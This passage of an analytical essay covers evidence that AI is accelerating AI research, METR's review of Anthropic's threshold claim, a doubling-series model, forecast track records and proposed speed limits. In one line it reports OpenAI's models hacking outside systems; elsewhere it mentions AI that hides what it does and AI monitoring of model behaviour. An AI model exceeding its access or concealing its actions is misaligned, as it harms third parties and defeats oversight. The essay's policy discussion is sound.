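- On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its expectations and overall progress and not by its current models.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic said in a system card that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card and the filing can both be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is going.

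When the evidence that a threshold has been crossed arrives late, it makes sense to act on the expectation of crossing it. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research that produced those scores is finished, and the models may already be working on their successors. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

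The measured evidence was close to the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in its August risk report, and METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold. Few measurements of anything as vague as AI progress are precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that waited for certainty would wait a long time.

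In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey. Its argument also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, which is roughly what METR found six months later.

Crossing the threshold didn't trigger a prepared response. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy, as Zinner summarizes it, includes plans to record all critical AI development work, to have AI search those records for suspicious behavior by people or models, and to test its safeguards much more rigorously.

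### Whether each improvement speeds the next

A doubled pace is alarming or manageable depending on what happens next. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, all the doublings together take

12 + 12*r* + 12*r*² + … = 12 / (1 − *r*) months

With *r* at 0.7, that comes to 40 months, however many doublings there are.

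| Doubling | Months it takes | Research speed afterwards | Months left of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 2 times | 28 |
| 2nd | 8.4 | 4 times | 19.6 |
| 3rd | 5.9 | 8 times | 13.7 |
| 5th | 2.9 | 32 times | 6.7 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 1,024 times | 1.1 |

Limits on computing power, energy or physics would eventually end the doublings, but the usefulness of a warning depends on how much happens before then. If *r* is exactly 1, the tenth doubling comes after ten years. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the tenth comes after 26 years, and there is no explosion.

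The calculation also shows the effect of recognizing the warning sign late. If preparation takes five years and begins on the first day, it finishes by the end of the series only if *r* is at least 0.8. If people start after the first doubling, *r* has to be at least 0.83. At these minimum values, they finish just as the series ends, and an AI might be dangerous well before that. Nobody has measured *r*, because one doubling isn't enough to calculate a ratio.

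Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the doubling METR found implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
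2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and the computers for experiments don't increase, the amount of research labor has to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first. After several months of faster progress the remaining ideas take more work, so the figure today may be around ten.

Anthropic's staff have informally estimated the gain at about 12 times. That is a striking match, but METR has found that people answer such surveys unreliably.

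Cotra's main conclusion is that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, as faster researchers build better AI that makes them faster still. But her figures also give a reason to doubt this. If doubling the pace once took ten times as much labor, doubling it again will take another large multiple, and an even larger one as ideas get harder to find. The ratio is below 1 only if AI provides that second multiple sooner than it provided the first.

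In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examined each link in the loop separately. He found the first link, from better AI to more research labor, much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in the models had greatly increased the labor they could supply. He was less sure about the next link, from more labor to more progress. Economists have suggested that extra labor would achieve little without extra computers for experiments. A doubling of progress without a matching increase in compute would refute the strong form of that view, but if Tadepalli is right that research compute grew too, the evidence against it is weaker. Compute could still become the bottleneck later. Some new methods might also work only in larger training runs, which AI labor can't immediately make cheaper.

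METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson concluded that the loop "could go either way". He added that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop never took off, and that we couldn't handle that either. If AI progress runs two and a half times as fast, a preparation that could take five years at today's pace has to be finished in two.

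### How well people have seen it coming

If people could predict when the warning sign would appear, they could make up for a short response time by starting early. Recent forecasts have a mixed record, and most of the errors have been in the same direction.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November results were about a working week, which is close to the 40 hours that had seemed fairly unlikely in January and well below the revised forecast. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between. Still, a well-informed forecaster at METR made a prediction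 that was much too low and then, within two months, one that was probably too high.

A larger sample comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve during 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

| What they predicted | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks, with human experts scoring 1 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
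| Professional hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well but did badly on most other questions. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. The last row is discouraging for anyone who hopes the public will respond to warning signs, because people who follow AI closely expected worry to spread about three times as far as it did.

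The respondents were not typical, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. But those who expected such machines soon predicted benchmark scores no better than those who expected them later. Someone who correctly predicts next year's scores can therefore still be wrong about what they lead to.

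In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own predictions were more aggressive than most, yet he predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

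The specialists on research automation made the same kind of mistake. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Todd's review covers a period in which progress sped up, so slow forecasts were almost bound to look bad. In earlier decades, the embarrassing predictions were usually those that expected advances too soon, like Good's. The recent misses are a reason to allow for faster progress than we expect, but they don't show that the boldest forecast is right.

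Current forecasts differ widely. On November 10, the AI Futures Project announced that every author of its latest update thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

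Part of that gap comes from the definitions. Replacing a few thousand AI researchers is a much smaller achievement than automating all work, and a person could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2040. The rest comes from disagreement about the feedback loop and about whether benchmark scores are good evidence of performance on other work. A five-year preparation that starts now will finish about four years late if the AI Futures Project is right, and with years to spare if Erdil is right. Erdil can't be very sure of his view, though, because he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

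### What people did about earlier signs

Machines have already reached several milestones that people once proposed as warning signs. The researchers on a panel Yudkowsky questioned were confident that no machine would soon score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. In 2019, *WinoGrande*, by Sakaguchi and colleagues, reported a machine score of about 90% on them. The field responded mainly with a harder set of puzzles, which the same paper introduced.

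In 2025 Jones and Bergen ran a version of Turing's test in which a judge spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine and then decided which was which. They reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. The result made news for a few days. By then most people had used a chatbot, knew what it got wrong, and no longer thought fluent conversation proved much.

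Etzioni's conversational warning sign, an AI that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic, had already appeared by 2023. It did produce a reaction. In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute later that year, and developers began to publish the safety policies that contain their thresholds.

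The reaction in 2026 has been stronger, and much of it has come from inside the industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

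Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start". On the same day the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. At least some people at OpenAI had recognized a sign in time, but their warnings did not prevent the hacking.

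At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and powers to pace development at the frontier. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

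The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested that the law set the wait at 60 to 90 days. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

In the series with *r* at 0.7, a long enough fixed wait causes a large delay. Suppose each doubling requires one new model and the wait adds its full length to each. Ten doublings would take 39 months without a wait, about 43 months with a 14-day wait and about 69 months with a 90-day wait. No doubling could then be shorter than the wait, so it would most slow the later ones, which would otherwise take days. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A rival that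 didn't wait could also overtake one that did.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had written that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. He now thought 85 was a more accurate figure than 50. Amodei does call the wait a "first small step" and an experiment, and outsiders can at least hold his company to the 14 days.

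Others object to who is asking. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, usually by making life harder for competitors. The suspicion has some basis, because audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. But a wait that applies to the strongest models falls mainly on the leading companies, including Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's position, but he agrees that a commercial race could end badly and doubts that the people winning it should be allowed to police themselves. Sacks's objection leads to fewer rules and Karpf's to stricter ones written by somebody else, so the charge of self-interest doesn't settle what the rules should be.

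Congress has not passed any of Amodei's proposals. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so a law is unlikely before then. The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Etzioni's confidence and Yudkowsky's doubt

Etzioni was right that signs would come before a catastrophe, and that people would use some of the time to respond. Nearly four years passed between the first chatbots that could hold a substantive conversation and Anthropic's announcement in November. In those years governments founded testing institutes, developers set thresholds, and outside evaluators got access to unreleased models. None of this existed when Etzioni wrote in early 2020.

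The two jobs Etzioni expected people to finish in those four years are still undone. No international agreement settles what AI must never do. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence and could not confidently rule out misalignment in models weaker than those now being built. Etzioni seems to have pictured an ordinary off-switch, which could easily be designed in four years, but that has not been enough time to work out how to keep control of a system that can hide what it is doing.

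Yudkowsky predicted that no sign would create agreement that the time had come to act, and so far none has. Cotra, Davidson and Tadepalli read the same public pages of the METR assessment and reacted differently. Cotra considered it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. It moved Davidson strongly towards expecting automated AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli argued that AI had caused less than half of the acceleration. Yudkowsky did not foresee that more than a thousand employees would call for a slowdown, followed by the head of a leading laboratory. His comparison with a smoke-filled room assumed that people stay seated because everybody else looks calm. In 2026 many of the people closest to the technology have publicly warned of the danger, but their companies continue to train the next model because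 their competitors are doing the same.

This obstacle differs from the one in his essay, and a clearer sign wouldn't remove it. A developer that is sure of the danger still loses ground by stopping alone. Anthropic gives this reason for not adopting its strictest recommendations by itself. An agreement made before the sign appears, which settles the measurement and the response, would help more than a better sign. But negotiating one also takes time. Getting from the employees' letter to a 14-day wait at one company took four months. If METR's main estimate is right, AI at that company advanced as much in those four months as it used to in nearly eight.
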